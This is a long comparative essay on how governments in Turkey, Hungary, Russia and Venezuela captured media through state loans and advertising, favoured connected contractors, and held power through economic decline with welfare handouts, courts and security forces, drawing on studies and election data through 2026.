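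In March 2018 Doğan sold all its media to the Demirören group, which has interests in energy, mining and construction, for 916 million dollars. The state bank Ziraat lent Demirören 675 million of this for ten years, with no repayments in the first two, according to Global Media Registry's *Demirören Group*. Other reports put the loan as high as 800 million. Two other state banks had made a similar loan in 2008, when they lent 750 million dollars to Çalık Holding, a company with links to the government, to buy the newspaper Sabah, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish public bank financing Erdoğan-ally takeover of Doğan media*.

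Demirören replaced editors and dismissed several experienced journalists. The Reuters Institute found that the group's outlets then supported the government more openly, though they had already become less critical before the sale.

By October 2021 Demirören was trying to renegotiate 800 million dollars of media debt with the state bank Ziraat, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish media owner Demirören's debt revamp talks now cover $2B* (2021). One person familiar with the talks said the group had difficulty making money from its main businesses. A company that cannot repay a state bank has good reason to please the government, whatever its owners think of the government.

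### Hungary's new contractors

Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán's and former mayor of the village where Orbán has a house, became Hungary's richest person while his companies won state contracts. The Financial Times calculated that 42 companies belonging to 13 people with ties to the government received 14 percent of all the money awarded in state tenders under Orbán, according to Money.pl's *Oligarchowie Orbana chcą udobruchać nową władzę* (2026).

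This is a lot of money for 13 people, but large builders win many contracts in any country. To measure favouritism, researchers have to compare connected companies with similar unconnected ones. *Procuring misallocation* (Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues, 2024) found that politically connected firms in Bulgaria were 18 to 32 percent more likely to win public contracts. If an unconnected firm had a 20 percent chance of winning, a connected one would have a chance of about 24 to 26 percent.

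### State advertising for favourable coverage

The best evidence of a two-way exchange in Hungary comes from advertising. State-owned companies, such as the national lottery, advertise in newspapers, so the government can use their advertising budgets to reward friendly newspaper owners. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, studied whether it did this and what it got in return. An earlier version, Szeidl and Szucs (2017), contains the detailed figures.

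Researchers compared the advertising of 200 state-owned Hungarian companies with that of 500 private ones between 1994 and 2016. If both groups only wanted to reach customers, they should have chosen similar newspapers. The comparison centres on Lajos Simicska, Orbán's college roommate, whose companies owned most right-wing media until 2015.

Simicska's main newspaper was Magyar Nemzet, and its chief left-wing rival was Népszabadság. Private companies divided their advertising between the two roughly according to circulation, whoever was in power. State-owned companies did much the same under left-wing governments, but under right-wing ones they moved an extra 37 percentage points of their spending to Magyar Nemzet.

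In 2011 a business partner of Simicska's bought Metropol, a free tabloid handed out at metro stations. Within a month, the paper's share of state-owned companies' newspaper advertising rose from 20 to 50 percent, while its share of private advertising stayed low. Metropol's readers cannot have changed that fast, so a wish by the companies to reach different readers under a right-wing government is unlikely to explain the increase.

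State-owned companies favoured Simicska's billboards as well as his newspapers. His group bought several billboard companies in 2009, when they had less than 30 percent of state-owned companies' billboard advertising. After Orbán won the 2010 election, their share rose to more than 80 percent. The government might have supported the newspapers because it shared their values, but that would not explain the shift in billboard advertising, since billboards have no editorial content.

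To find out what the government got in return, Szeidl and Szucs counted articles about corruption scandals. After Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly in February 2015, state-owned companies cut the share of their newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies from over 60 percent to under 20. Magyar Nemzet, one of the two, then covered corruption more. Before the quarrel, it had devoted slightly less of its coverage to these scandals than a smaller right-wing paper that Simicska did not own. Afterwards, it devoted about 70 percent more than that paper.

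In 2016 a business group connected to a cousin of Orbán's ally, the governor of the central bank, bought Origo, one of Hungary's two main news websites. State-owned companies shifted their online advertising sharply towards it. The share of Origo's articles that dealt with corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival, Index.

The billboards also gave Fidesz a direct advantage in elections. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, Fidesz placed 31 percentage points more of its billboard advertising on Simicska's sites than private companies did, while other parties placed 22 points less than private companies. Szeidl and Szucs think his companies gave Fidesz discounts and limited the space available to its rivals.

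Some of these owners may have covered the government favourably because they believed in it. In the 2021 article, Szeidl and Szucs use a model to separate owners' beliefs from the exchange of favours, and conclude that both mattered. State advertising can also affect which beliefs owners hold by influencing who buys newspapers, because it makes a newspaper worth more to a buyer who supports the government.

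The comparison is valid only if private advertisers chose outlets freely. They may not have, since Átlátszó's *This is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary* describes threats and blackmail in the private market. If private companies also moved their advertising to government-friendly outlets under pressure, the study understates how much the government favoured those outlets.

### Threats in Russia and cheap dollars in Venezuela

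Putin relied more on threats. Soon after he became president, he reportedly signaled to leading businessmen that they could keep the companies they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, instead financed opposition parties and complained publicly about official corruption.

Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, in October 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. The tax authorities demanded more than 20 billion dollars from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit, which soon passed to the state oil company Rosneft. Yukos had used aggressive methods to avoid tax, but other oil companies had used similar ones and survived. Its fate gave every other owner a reason to keep quiet, even without state contracts as a reward.

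Venezuela's government used currency controls. From February 2003, soon after the strike against Chávez, companies had to apply to a state agency to buy dollars at the official price. The controls had an economic purpose, since money was leaving the country fast, but they also made it harder for owners to protect themselves by moving capital abroad.

The gap between the official and black-market prices made an approval very valuable. In late 2013 a dollar cost 6.3 bolívars officially and about ten times as much on the black market, so a company that received a million dollars paid 6.3 million bolívars for currency worth around 60 million. A company that was refused dollars might be unable to import the parts it needed. Officials could therefore enrich or ruin a private company that had never sold anything to the state. The gap also attracted fraud, so not every dollar that went to a dubious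 importer was a reward for loyalty.

### Are the owners loyal or dependent?

When a government stops giving contracts to business owners, those who share its beliefs can be expected to stay on its side, and those who merely depended on it to turn against it or look for a new patron.

Simicska behaved more like a dependent partner, since his newspaper became more critical after he lost the state's advertising. But that advertising began to fall a few months before the public quarrel, so it is unclear which of the two men ended the alliance. The government survived his defection. New pro-government media soon appeared under several owners without close business ties to one another, so no single owner could do as much damage by leaving. Simicska closed Magyar Nemzet after Fidesz won again in 2018.

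In Turkey, the religious movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen was allied with the AKP, and companies linked to it won more contracts after the 2008 change in the law. When the government fined Doğan, the movement's newspapers defended it against the charge of muzzling the press. But in 2010 and 2011, Gülen-linked companies won very few of the huge new highway contracts. The alliance broke up publicly in 2013, and the movement's media then attacked the government over corruption.

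Meyersson suggests that the two sides were fighting over how to divide the spoils, since the movement's journalists had not objected earlier. The order of events supports this, but the movement had followers in the police and the courts, so the two sides were competing for control of the state as well as contracts.

Demirören's case also looks more like dependence. In a recording of a phone call leaked in 2014, Erdoğan apparently scolds the group's founder over a news story and demands that he fire those responsible, and the founder is heard crying. His fear doesn't rule out that he backed the government out of conviction, but the call suggests that conviction alone did not keep his newspapers loyal.

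Hungary's government changed in 2026, and that September Mészáros said he was ready to work with the new one to protect large Hungarian-owned businesses, according to Portfolio's *Végre elárulta Mészáros Lőrinc, mi lesz hatalmas cégbirodalmával a Fidesz veresége után* (2026). Money.pl reports that other owners close to Orbán also tried to win over the new prime minister, who refused any deal. Such offers are easy to make and do not reveal what the owners believe, but they show how quickly owners can look for a new patron.

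Contractors, like AKP supporters who receive aid, may fear the next government, which could prosecute them as well as cut off their income. That fear can keep them loyal before an election, but once the government has lost, the same fear gives them a strong reason to seek good relations with its successor.

### The cost to competition and growth

Favouritism makes public spending less efficient even when the projects get built. *Political Connections and Public Procurement in Turkey* (2016), a study of 17,937 large construction contracts, found that politically connected companies received higher prices than others and that less competitive tenders cost the public more. Large public contracts in Turkey were worth 8.5 percent of the country's output by 2011. If favouritism raised their prices by a hypothetical 10 percent, taxpayers would lose almost 0.8 percent of output every year.

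Szeidl and Szucs estimated the waste directly for Hungarian advertising. Different newspapers reach different people, so a company that advertises too much in one of them loses potential customers. The loss depends on how far state-owned companies' advertising choices differ from those of private companies, and on how easily an advertisement in one newspaper can replace one in another.

If private companies divide their spending equally between two newspapers but a state-owned company puts 90 percent into one, the state-owned company wastes about 13 percent of its budget. This assumes that the newspapers are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of 3 in the model). The actual waste under right-wing governments averaged between 9 and 33 percent. By the researchers' preferred estimate, each dollar the government passed to friendly media cost it about $1.90.

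Competition for Turkish contracts also declined. Kutlay and Yıldırım (2024), in *Authoritarian populist turn and market capture in Turkey*, examined all 867,260 public procurement deals between 2010 and 2019. They measured competition by the "effective number" of companies winning contracts, which is lower when the work is divided less equally. By the usual formula, ten companies count as ten if they have equal shares, but as little more than one if a single company has 90 percent of the work. The effective number fell substantially for both small and large contracts, especially after 2013.

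One study that Esen and Gumuscu cited found that companies with ties to the AKP increased their sales, output and profits faster than other companies. They may have been better run, but guaranteed contracts would also produce faster growth. If the contracts explain it, the economy gains little from these companies' growth, because they are taking work from rivals who might have done it more cheaply. This encourages those rivals to seek connections in the party rather than invest in better machinery.

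## Governments that stayed in power through economic decline

The governments of Turkey, Venezuela and Russia stayed in power through long periods of economic trouble after their booms ended. Erdoğan and Putin are still in office, and it took a foreign military operation to remove Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor. This is surprising if these governments kept public support by raising incomes and handing out benefits, because they should then have lost it when the money ran short.

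A government can survive a downturn by winning more votes than its rivals, and benefits for the public can help to explain why people still vote for it. A government can also lose public support and stay in office by force, by jailing the strongest rival, overriding an elected legislature or ignoring an election result. Public benefits do little to explain this kind of survival, which depends more on what soldiers, police and judges receive.

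### Growth and re-election across countries

Brender and Drazen (2008), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, studied elections in 74 countries between 1960 and 2003. In developing countries and new democracies, leaders were more likely to win re-election if the economy had grown faster over their whole term. Growth in the election year alone did not have this effect, and larger budget deficits did not help leaders anywhere. Handouts just before an election therefore seem to help leaders less than years of growth, although a deficit is a crude measure of handouts.

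Welfare may soften the effect of a bad economy on votes. *Welfare, Corruption, and the Economic Vote of Punishment* (Hazama, 2023) reviews research which found that votes depend less on the economy in countries with stronger social protection. But most of this research did not determine whether welfare makes voters less angry in bad times, which would help a government survive, or merely less grateful in good ones.

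*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) examines 51 presidents and prime ministers since 1900 who claimed to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite, including Erdoğan, Orbán and Chávez. It compares each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the populist took office. Fifteen years later, income per head was about 10 percent lower than in the comparison mix. Even so, these leaders stayed in office about twice as long as other leaders.

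Voters may not notice that their income is lower than it would have been without a populist government. If income in the comparison countries rose from 100 to 150, a 10% shortfall would still leave income under the populist at about 135. People would be much better off than before and could not see what they had missed. Turkey's inflation and Venezuela's collapse are harder tests of voters' loyalty because nobody could overlook them.

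### Why Erdoğan won in 2023

Turkish voters approved a strong presidency in April 2017. Before the first election under that system, in June 2018, Erdoğan told Turks that if they gave him the power, they would see how he dealt with interest rates. He holds that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. An independent central bank could have refused to act on his theory. But Turkey had five central bank governors in the five years after 2018, and the bank cut its main rate from 19 percent in September 2021 to 8.5 percent in early 2023. The lira fell sharply, and official inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022, according to Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues.

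In February 2023 an earthquake killed more than 50,000 people and exposed how badly the Turkish state had enforced its building rules. Erdoğan still won the presidential election that May, with 49.5 percent in the first round and 52.2 percent in the second, almost the same as his winning share in 2018.

Low interest rates had caused much of Turkey's inflation, but they had also kept firms open. Kutlay and Öniş (2023), in *Governance Crises and Resilience of Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the crisis was not deep or widespread enough to break the government's support. Cheap credit and foreign borrowing kept the economy growing, and unemployment did not surge. Workers whose wages buy less have reason to complain, but they still have more to lose than people without jobs. In the 2001 crisis, the economy shrank, and all three governing parties then lost every seat.

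The government also gave many voters new benefits before the election. In December 2022 it abolished the minimum retirement age for about 2.2 million people, letting them draw a state pension immediately. Days before the vote, Erdoğan announced a 45 percent pay rise for some 700,000 public workers. Households got cheaper electricity and a month of free natural gas.

Low-paid workers had some protection from inflation. The government tripled the minimum wage with increases of 51 percent in January 2022, 29 percent that July and 55 percent in January 2023. By official figures, consumer prices did not quite double over the same period, though independent economists thought these figures were too low. University professors earned 6.6 times the minimum wage in 2014 but only 3.9 times by early 2023. The educated middle classes of the big cities lost the most, and many of them already voted for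 the opposition. In the 25 largest cities, the opposition's candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, got 459,000 more votes than Erdoğan.

Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues report that Turkey's spending on social assistance rose from 43 billion lira in 2018 to nearly 152 billion in 2023, but prices rose about as much, so the real increase was small. The assistance still reached 18 million of the country's 85 million people a year. Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues think recipients probably preferred Erdoğan because they expected to keep their aid under him or feared losing it without him.

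The appeal of the early pensions is harder to explain by fear of losing them, because the opposition had promised the same reform and pensioners had little reason to think that Kılıçdaroğlu would reverse it. They could still be grateful to Erdoğan for introducing it.

### How Turkish voters judged the economy

Aytaç (2024), in *Economic voting in the 2023 Turkish general election*, found from surveys that voters still cared about the economy. Most thought it was in poor shape, and those who did were less likely to vote for the government. But AKP supporters judged the economy about as favourably as they had in 2018, while everyone else had become much more negative.

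AKP supporters may really have suffered less, since they were less likely to live in expensive cities. But party loyalty can also change how people see the economy. The nationalist MHP was in opposition in 2015 but allied with the AKP by 2018. Over those three years, its voters' average rating of the economy rose from 3.3 to 5.4, while the average for all voters rose only from 4.3 to 4.7. Changes in MHP voters' finances seem unlikely to explain why their rating rose so much more.

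The opposition also failed to convince enough people that it would manage the economy better. Among voters who did not feel close to any party, 38 percent expected the economy to get worse if Erdoğan won, and 26 percent expected this if Kılıçdaroğlu won. But these voters made up only about a fifth of the sample, so Kılıçdaroğlu's advantage among them helped him little. Voters who expected their own finances to improve were also more likely to choose Erdoğan. Russians who trusted Putin to bring back the boom had behaved similarly during the 2009 recession.

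The AKP did less well than its leader. Its share of the parliamentary vote fell from 42.6 percent in 2018 to 35.6 percent. Some of its former voters moved to allied parties, which let them show their displeasure without bringing the opposition to power.

Kılıçdaroğlu's alliance had promised to restore the parliamentary system, so the election gave Turks a chance to bring back the checks they had voted to remove in 2017. But some people voted for Erdoğan for reasons other than support for the strong presidency.

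### Does welfare protect a government from blame?

Hazama tested this with a survey of 1,999 Turks taken just after the June 2018 election. Respondents said whether the national economy had improved or worsened over the past year, and rated public healthcare, social assistance and the fight against corruption. Hazama then examined how these answers together predicted a vote for the AKP.

People who thought the economy had worsened were less likely to vote for the governing AKP than people who saw no change, but those who thought it had improved were no more likely to vote for it.

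Hazama found that a good opinion of social assistance or healthcare raised support for the AKP, but no more among voters who thought the economy was getting worse than among those who saw no change. The effect was weaker among those who thought it was improving. If welfare had protected the government from blame, the effect should have been strongest among voters who saw the economy getting worse. A good opinion of the government's record on fighting corruption did matter more among these voters.

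Voters may have counted on the aid as part of their income, in which case they would feel a loss when inflation reduced its value. They may also tolerate hardship more if they do not think officials are getting rich from it. But the evidence is thin. The result for corruption would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if there were no real relationship, and people who rated one policy highly tended to rate them all highly. Hazama also measured what people thought of welfare, not whether they received it.

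Hazama also cites a study by Özel and Yıldırım of support for the strong presidency. It found that receiving social assistance did not by itself make people more likely to back the government. Only recipients who feared a cut in their benefits if the government lost the referendum were more likely to do so. This is some of the best evidence that dependence on benefits can lead people to accept the removal of checks, although loyal AKP voters may also have been readier to believe that the opposition would cut their aid.

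### Defeat under austerity

After winning the 2023 election, Erdoğan let a new economic team raise interest rates, the opposite of what he had recommended. The central bank increased its main rate from 8.5 percent to 50 percent by March 2024. Esen and Gumuscu (2024), in *How Turkey's Opposition Won Big*, write that the handouts of 2023 had left little money for that month's local elections, and that the middle and lower classes bore the cost of reducing inflation.

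The main opposition party, the CHP, won 37.8 percent of the vote and the AKP 35.5 percent. The CHP had come out ahead for the first time in decades, and it now governed six of the seven largest cities. Some AKP voters chose New Welfare, a small Islamist party that had backed Erdoğan in 2023, which let them protest without voting for secular politicians.

Turnout fell from around 90 percent in 2023 to 76 percent. Esen and Gumuscu think that many longtime AKP supporters stayed home, though most of the missing voters lived in Kurdish provinces. A ballot analysis published on Yetkin Report, a Turkish news site, disputes that low AKP turnout was the main reason for the result.

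The two elections came only ten months apart and had many of the same voters, so the contrast suggests that the handouts had helped Erdoğan. But inflation had also risen, from 44 percent in April 2023 to about 68 percent in March 2024. And because the presidency was not at stake in 2024, discontented supporters could punish the AKP without losing Erdoğan. Esen and Gumuscu give weight to both the economy and the lower stakes.

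### From losing votes to prosecuting rivals

Ekrem İmamoğlu, the CHP mayor of Istanbul, won re-election in 2024 and became Erdoğan's most likely challenger for the presidency. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled his degree, and presidential candidates must have one. Police arrested him the next day, just before the CHP was to nominate him. Huge protests followed, but he remained in jail.

İmamoğlu and more than 400 other defendants went on trial for corruption in March 2026. On 18 November, a court sentenced İmamoğlu to a further two years and one month in prison over the CHP's 2023 leadership contest and banned him from politics, as Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had accused him and others of offering delegates inducements to vote for Özgür Özel, who won. İmamoğlu denies the charges and is appealing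 against two earlier bans.

The court acquitted the mayor of İzmir, who had left the CHP for the AKP, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası* (2026). The government maintains that the courts are independent. A popular mayor can be corrupt, and an acquittal may be correct, but defendants in such trials now have an obvious reason to change parties. The latest sentence could also let Erdoğan's supporters take control of Istanbul, according to The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026), even though the AKP lost the mayoral elections there in 2019 and 2024.

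Erdoğan stayed in power through the inflation of 2022 and 2023 mainly by winning votes. The election was unfair, but its result reflected how people had voted. Since 2025 he has relied more on courts that his party staffed when it was winning elections easily.

### Venezuela after the oil money

Maduro won Venezuela's April 2013 presidential election by only 1.5 percentage points, while oil still sold for about 100 dollars a barrel. By early 2016 the price had fallen below 30 dollars. Oil brought in nearly all of the country's export income, and the government had saved little of it. Between 2013 and 2020 the economy shrank by roughly three quarters, one of the worst collapses outside wartime.

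Venezuelan voters reacted quickly to the economic decline. In December 2015, when people were queuing for hours to buy food and inflation had passed 100 percent, the opposition won the legislative election with about 56 percent of the vote. It took 112 of the 167 seats, a two-thirds majority that would have let it replace judges and start rewriting the constitution. Poor neighbourhoods that had long supported Chávez voted against his party. One would expect this if many people had supported the government for what it delivered.

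The defeat did not reduce Maduro's power for long. Before the new legislature met, the old one appointed 13 supreme court judges. The court then suspended three opposition members, which removed the opposition's two-thirds majority. When the legislature seated them anyway, the court declared it in contempt and from then on struck down almost everything it passed. In October 2016 the court let Maduro adopt a budget without the legislature's approval. That month the electoral council halted a petition for a recall vote that polls suggested he would lose heavily. Chávez had faced a recall vote in 2004, but only after his missions had begun to reach people.

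In 2017 the government held an election for a new assembly with unlimited powers. The opposition boycotted it, and the assembly took over lawmaking. More than 120 people died during four months of protests.

With less money, Venezuela's government gave more of its help in forms that officials could withdraw. From April 2016, local committees linked to the ruling party sold boxes of subsidised food, which soon reached most households. In 2017 the government introduced a "homeland card" that recorded what help people received. At the 2018 presidential election, party workers set up stalls near polling stations where voters could scan their cards for a bonus that Maduro had promised.

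Economic collapse made small benefits matter more. In a hypothetical case, a box worth 10 dollars equals a tenth of the monthly income of a family earning 100 dollars, but half that of a family earning 20. If dependence on benefits kept voters loyal, its effect should have been stronger in these years than during the boom.

The government's food boxes did not win Nicolás Maduro a majority in Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024. The electoral council announced that he had won with about 52 percent, but it never published results for individual polling stations. The opposition collected printed tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed about 67 percent for its candidate, Edmundo González, and 30 percent for Maduro. Observers from the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, considered the tally sheets genuine. Millions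 of people who received food boxes must therefore have voted against Maduro.

The real balance of opinion was probably even worse for Maduro, because emigration had removed many of the people with most reason to oppose him. Nearly 8 million Venezuelans had left the country, and the authorities allowed very few of them to vote abroad. Kutlay and Öniş describe a milder version of this in Turkey, where the opposition grows weaker as educated people who have given up on politics leave.

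Security forces arrested some 2,000 people after Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, and the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, fled to Spain. President Nicolás Maduro could stay in power because the army and police still obeyed him. He had put a general in charge of the state oil company in 2017 and given officers control over food imports. Rewarding a few thousand officers costs much less than satisfying millions of voters, so a government can keep doing it even when it has little money.

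Maduro stayed in power through the economic collapse and a lost election until United States forces captured him in January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. She was supposed to serve for 90 days but was still in office in late October and had not called an election, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). She has promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado has returned from abroad to press for a vote in 2027.

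Whoever wins power in Venezuela will have little to hand out. Lopez (2026), in *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan*, puts the foreign debt the country must restructure at 237.5 billion dollars.

### Putin's rating while incomes fell

Russians' average income after inflation and taxes fell every year from 2014 to 2017, as the oil price dropped and Western governments imposed sanctions. By 2020 it was nearly a tenth below its 2013 level. Putin's approval in the Levada Center's polls did not fall in step with incomes.

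| Date | Approval of Putin | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 65% | Growth has slowed almost to zero |
| October 2014 | 88% | Russia has annexed Crimea |
| April 2018 | 82% | Incomes have fallen for four years |
| July 2018 | 67% | The government has announced a higher retirement age |
| April 2020 | 59% | The pandemic has closed many businesses |
| March 2022 | 83% | Russia has launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |

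Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and Putin's approval rating rose by more than 20 points within the year. Material benefits cannot explain the rise, since most Russians were about to become poorer. Treisman had expected the rating to fall if the economic slowdown hurt people's incomes, but it hardly fell for four years. Pride in regaining Crimea seems to have replaced growth as a reason to approve of Putin, at least for a time.

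Russia's 2018 pension reform reduced support for Putin. In June the government proposed raising the retirement age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. At the average pension of around 14,000 roubles a month, a five-year delay would cost a man about 840,000 roubles. About nine in ten Russians opposed the plan, and Putin's rating fell by some 15 points between April and July. He reduced the increase for women to five years, but his rating did not recover.

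Four years of falling incomes did Putin less harm than the announcement that the retirement age would rise. People could blame oil prices or sanctions for their lower incomes, but the government had clearly chosen to raise the retirement age. They had also come to regard a pension at 60 as theirs, so the change felt like a loss even to those decades from retirement.

The ruling party lost some elections that September because of the anger. In the Khabarovsk region, Sergei Furgal, a candidate from a usually compliant opposition party, beat the sitting governor with about 70 percent of the vote. Police arrested Furgal in July 2020 on charges of organising murders in the 2000s, which he denied, and tens of thousands of people marched in Khabarovsk for weeks. A court later sentenced him to 22 years in prison. As in Istanbul, voters were able to elect an opponent of the ruling party, but he was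 later removed from office.

Putin's approval rating was close to its lowest point when Russians voted on the constitutional amendments that let him run again. The same package guaranteed yearly pension increases and a minimum wage no lower than the official cost of living, and voters had to accept or reject it as a whole. Officially, 78 percent approved it on 1 July 2020, almost 20 points above Putin's own rating. Analysts found statistical signs of large-scale fraud, so the result is poor evidence that the pension guarantees won voters' support.

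### Payments in wartime

Putin's rating rose again after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before the war had brought most people any money. From August 2024 the federal government paid 400,000 roubles, more than four months' average wages, to anyone who signed a contract to fight, and many regions added much more. Weapons factories raised pay to compete for workers. Average real incomes grew by more than 5 percent in 2023 and more than 7 percent in 2024.

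These payments went mostly to poorer regions and may have kept families there from turning against the war. But the state paid for military service and factory work, not votes. It had also made opposition far more dangerous. Under laws from March 2022, people can go to prison for up to 15 years for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army.

In recent polls, most Russians still say they approve of Putin's work. The state-owned pollster VTsIOM put his approval at 72.3 percent for 16–22 November 2026, up 2.1 points, according to Vedomosti's *ВЦИОМ отметил рост доверия к Путину* (2026). FOM, which polls regularly for the Kremlin, found that 72 percent trusted him and 74 percent approved of his work, according to Vedomosti's *ФОМ* (2026). These figures probably overstate his support by an unknown amount, because some respondents may be afraid to tell a stranger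 that they disapprove.

In Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (2026), more than half of Russians said the country was going in the right direction, and many of them mentioned economic development and rising prosperity. A quarter said it was going in the wrong direction, citing higher prices and taxes, falling living standards and the long war. As in Turkey, supporters and critics of the government disagree about whether life is getting better. A government may need to deliver less when its supporters believe they are prospering than when they compare its promises with their pay.

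## Hungary's 2026 election

Orbán's government also went through a long economic slump, but it was voted out. On 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Fidesz got 38.6 percent and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), and a far-right party took the other six. Turnout was almost 80 percent, a record.

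Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, belonged to Fidesz for about twenty years before breaking with it in early 2024. Fidesz tried to stop his rise with another round of benefits, so the election is a good test of how much benefits can boost support for a government when most people think their lives are getting worse.

### A stagnant economy and suspended EU money

Inflation in Hungary passed 25 percent in early 2023, the worst surge in the European Union. Reuters' *Orban's giveaways still not turning election tide in Hungary* (2025) reports that the income tax refunds before the 2022 election had helped fuel the surge, so benefits that may have helped Fidesz in 2022 hurt it in 2026. The economy had two brief recessions in 2023 and 2024 and was still barely growing in 2025. By November 2025 inflation was back in the central bank's target range, but prices stayed high. Food cost almost as much as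 the EU average, while full-time pay was the third lowest in the bloc.

Wages rose more slowly than prices in 2023 and faster than prices in 2024. Even so, 69 percent of Hungarians thought living standards had fallen over the past four years, according to OSW's *Hungary election, no. 4*. As in Turkey, party loyalty probably affected how people judged the economy. Among Tisza voters, 93 percent thought living standards had fallen, but so did 38 percent of voters for the governing party, Fidesz.

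The government had also lost part of its EU funding, which had long paid for much of Hungary's public investment. Like oil income, this money let the government spend without taxing its own citizens, but it came from governments that could attach conditions. In 2022 the EU suspended part of the money over concerns about the rule of law. It released about 10.2 billion euros in 2023, after deciding that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, but billions more remained frozen.

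Weakening checks on power had therefore cost Hungary money. Tisza made getting the funds released a central promise, which gave even voters who didn't care about the courts themselves a material reason to want them more independent.

### The benefits and their cost

The table lists the main benefits whose costs are known. The figures for family tax cuts come from Daily News Hungary's *Let the spending begin*, and the figure for soldiers and police comes from Racz's *Fiscal cost of election campaign spending increases* (2025). A hundred billion forints is roughly 250 million euros.

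| Benefit | Cost in forints |
|---|---|
| Thirteenth monthly pension, which Orbán had restored in 2022 | 536 billion (in 2025) |
| Bonus of six months' pay for soldiers and police | 450 billion |
| Doubled tax allowance for families with children | 290 billion |
| First instalment of a fourteenth monthly pension | about 150 billion |
| No income tax for mothers under 40 with two children | 120 billion |
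| No income tax for mothers under 30 with one child | 40 billion |

The government also offered subsidised mortgages to first-time buyers and gave grants to hundreds of village pubs. The rating agency S&P put the cost of the new measures at about 2 percent of Hungary's annual output. Szabó estimates that households had gained more than that before the 2022 election.

Many of the individual payments were small. The new pension instalment came to about 62,000 forints, or 160 euros, for each of Hungary's 2.4 million pensioners. The bonus for about 100,000 soldiers and police was much larger, at some 4.5 million forints each. Even so, a serving army captain gave a damaging interview during the campaign about a planned military mission to Chad, and a former police captain described how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza.

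In November 2025 Orbán approved rapid aid for projects in 70 places, and the news site 444 found that these were towns where Magyar had recently campaigned, according to DW's *Hungary's Orban woos voters with cash incentives and smears* (2025). This resembles Turkey, where contested provinces gained most. Meanwhile the government took so much money from opposition-run Budapest that the city was close to bankruptcy.

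### Did the benefits move the polls?

The next table gives Tisza's lead over Fidesz among decided voters, in percentage points. The figures for 21 Research Centre come from Than and Szakacs's *Hungary PM Orban’s Fidesz narrows gap on opposition rival, opinion poll shows* (2025), Euromaidan Press' *Hungary’s opposition Tisza still leads the election, but the gap is closing* (2026) and Kiprinform's *Tisza widens lead over Orban's Fidesz ahead of April 12 election*. Most of the figures for Medián, another polling company, come from OSW and Telex's *Tisza leads by 55-35 among decided voters* (2026).

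| Date | 21 Research Centre | Medián | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 | | Orbán promises a fourteenth monthly pension |
| November 2025 | 7 | 10 | The pension campaign continues |
| January 2026 | 16 | 12 | New tax exemptions for mothers begin |
| February 2026 | | 20 | Pensioners, soldiers and police receive their extra payments |
| Early March 2026 | 14 | | |
| Late March 2026 | 19 | 23 | |

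Fidesz gained a little in November, mostly among people over 65, the group a pension promise should win over. But the gain was within the margin of error and had disappeared by December. Tisza's lead was larger after the payments arrived than when Orbán promised them.

Pollsters close to the government showed Fidesz ahead throughout, but Tisza won by 19.5 points, excluding postal votes from abroad. The result was closer to the polls by 21 Research Centre and Medián.

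Fidesz might have done even worse without the benefits, so the polls cannot rule out an effect. Medián found that people over 65 still preferred Fidesz by 47 to 29 percent, according to WTOP. Some may have stayed with the party because of their pensions, though older Hungarians also had other reasons to support it, such as its conservative values.

Tisza also made it safe for pensioners to leave Fidesz. It promised to keep the extra pension payments and the energy price cuts, double family benefits and raise the lowest pensions. Fidesz therefore had little advantage left on benefits. Orbán even advertised that his policies benefited people who did not vote for him, which gave those people no reason to start voting for him.

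### Why Fidesz lost

Falling living standards are an obvious part of the explanation, and OSW adds that memories of the good years from 2012 to 2019 had faded since the previous election. But Hungarians had been unhappy about prices for well over a year without turning to the older opposition parties. Inflation peaked in early 2023, and no opposition party overtook Fidesz in the polls until Tisza did in October 2024.

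This timing suggests that a credible challenger mattered a great deal. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) explains that Magyar claimed the same patriotic, centre-right ground as Fidesz. Conservatives could now punish the government without helping the left. Because they felt almost as close to Magyar as to Fidesz, a smaller grievance was enough to change their vote. Magyar also campaigned for two years in villages that earlier opposition leaders had seldom visited.

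By June 2025, 53 percent of Hungarians thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, while 44 percent thought so of Orbán. Political Capital argues that this ended the belief that Fidesz was bound to win, which had long discouraged its opponents. But in January 2026, more people still expected Fidesz to win (44 percent) than Tisza (39 percent), even though Tisza was well ahead in the polls.

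Fidesz's district candidates received 2.2 million votes, about a fifth fewer than the 2.8 million they received in 2022, even though turnout rose by about nine points. These figures only partly support Ésik's view that Fidesz kept its base but that people who had never voted before overwhelmed it.

Poor public services may explain why cash payments did not win the government more support, since a pension bonus does not shorten hospital queues. In one survey, 32 percent of Hungarians named the health system among the country's main problems, second only to prices.

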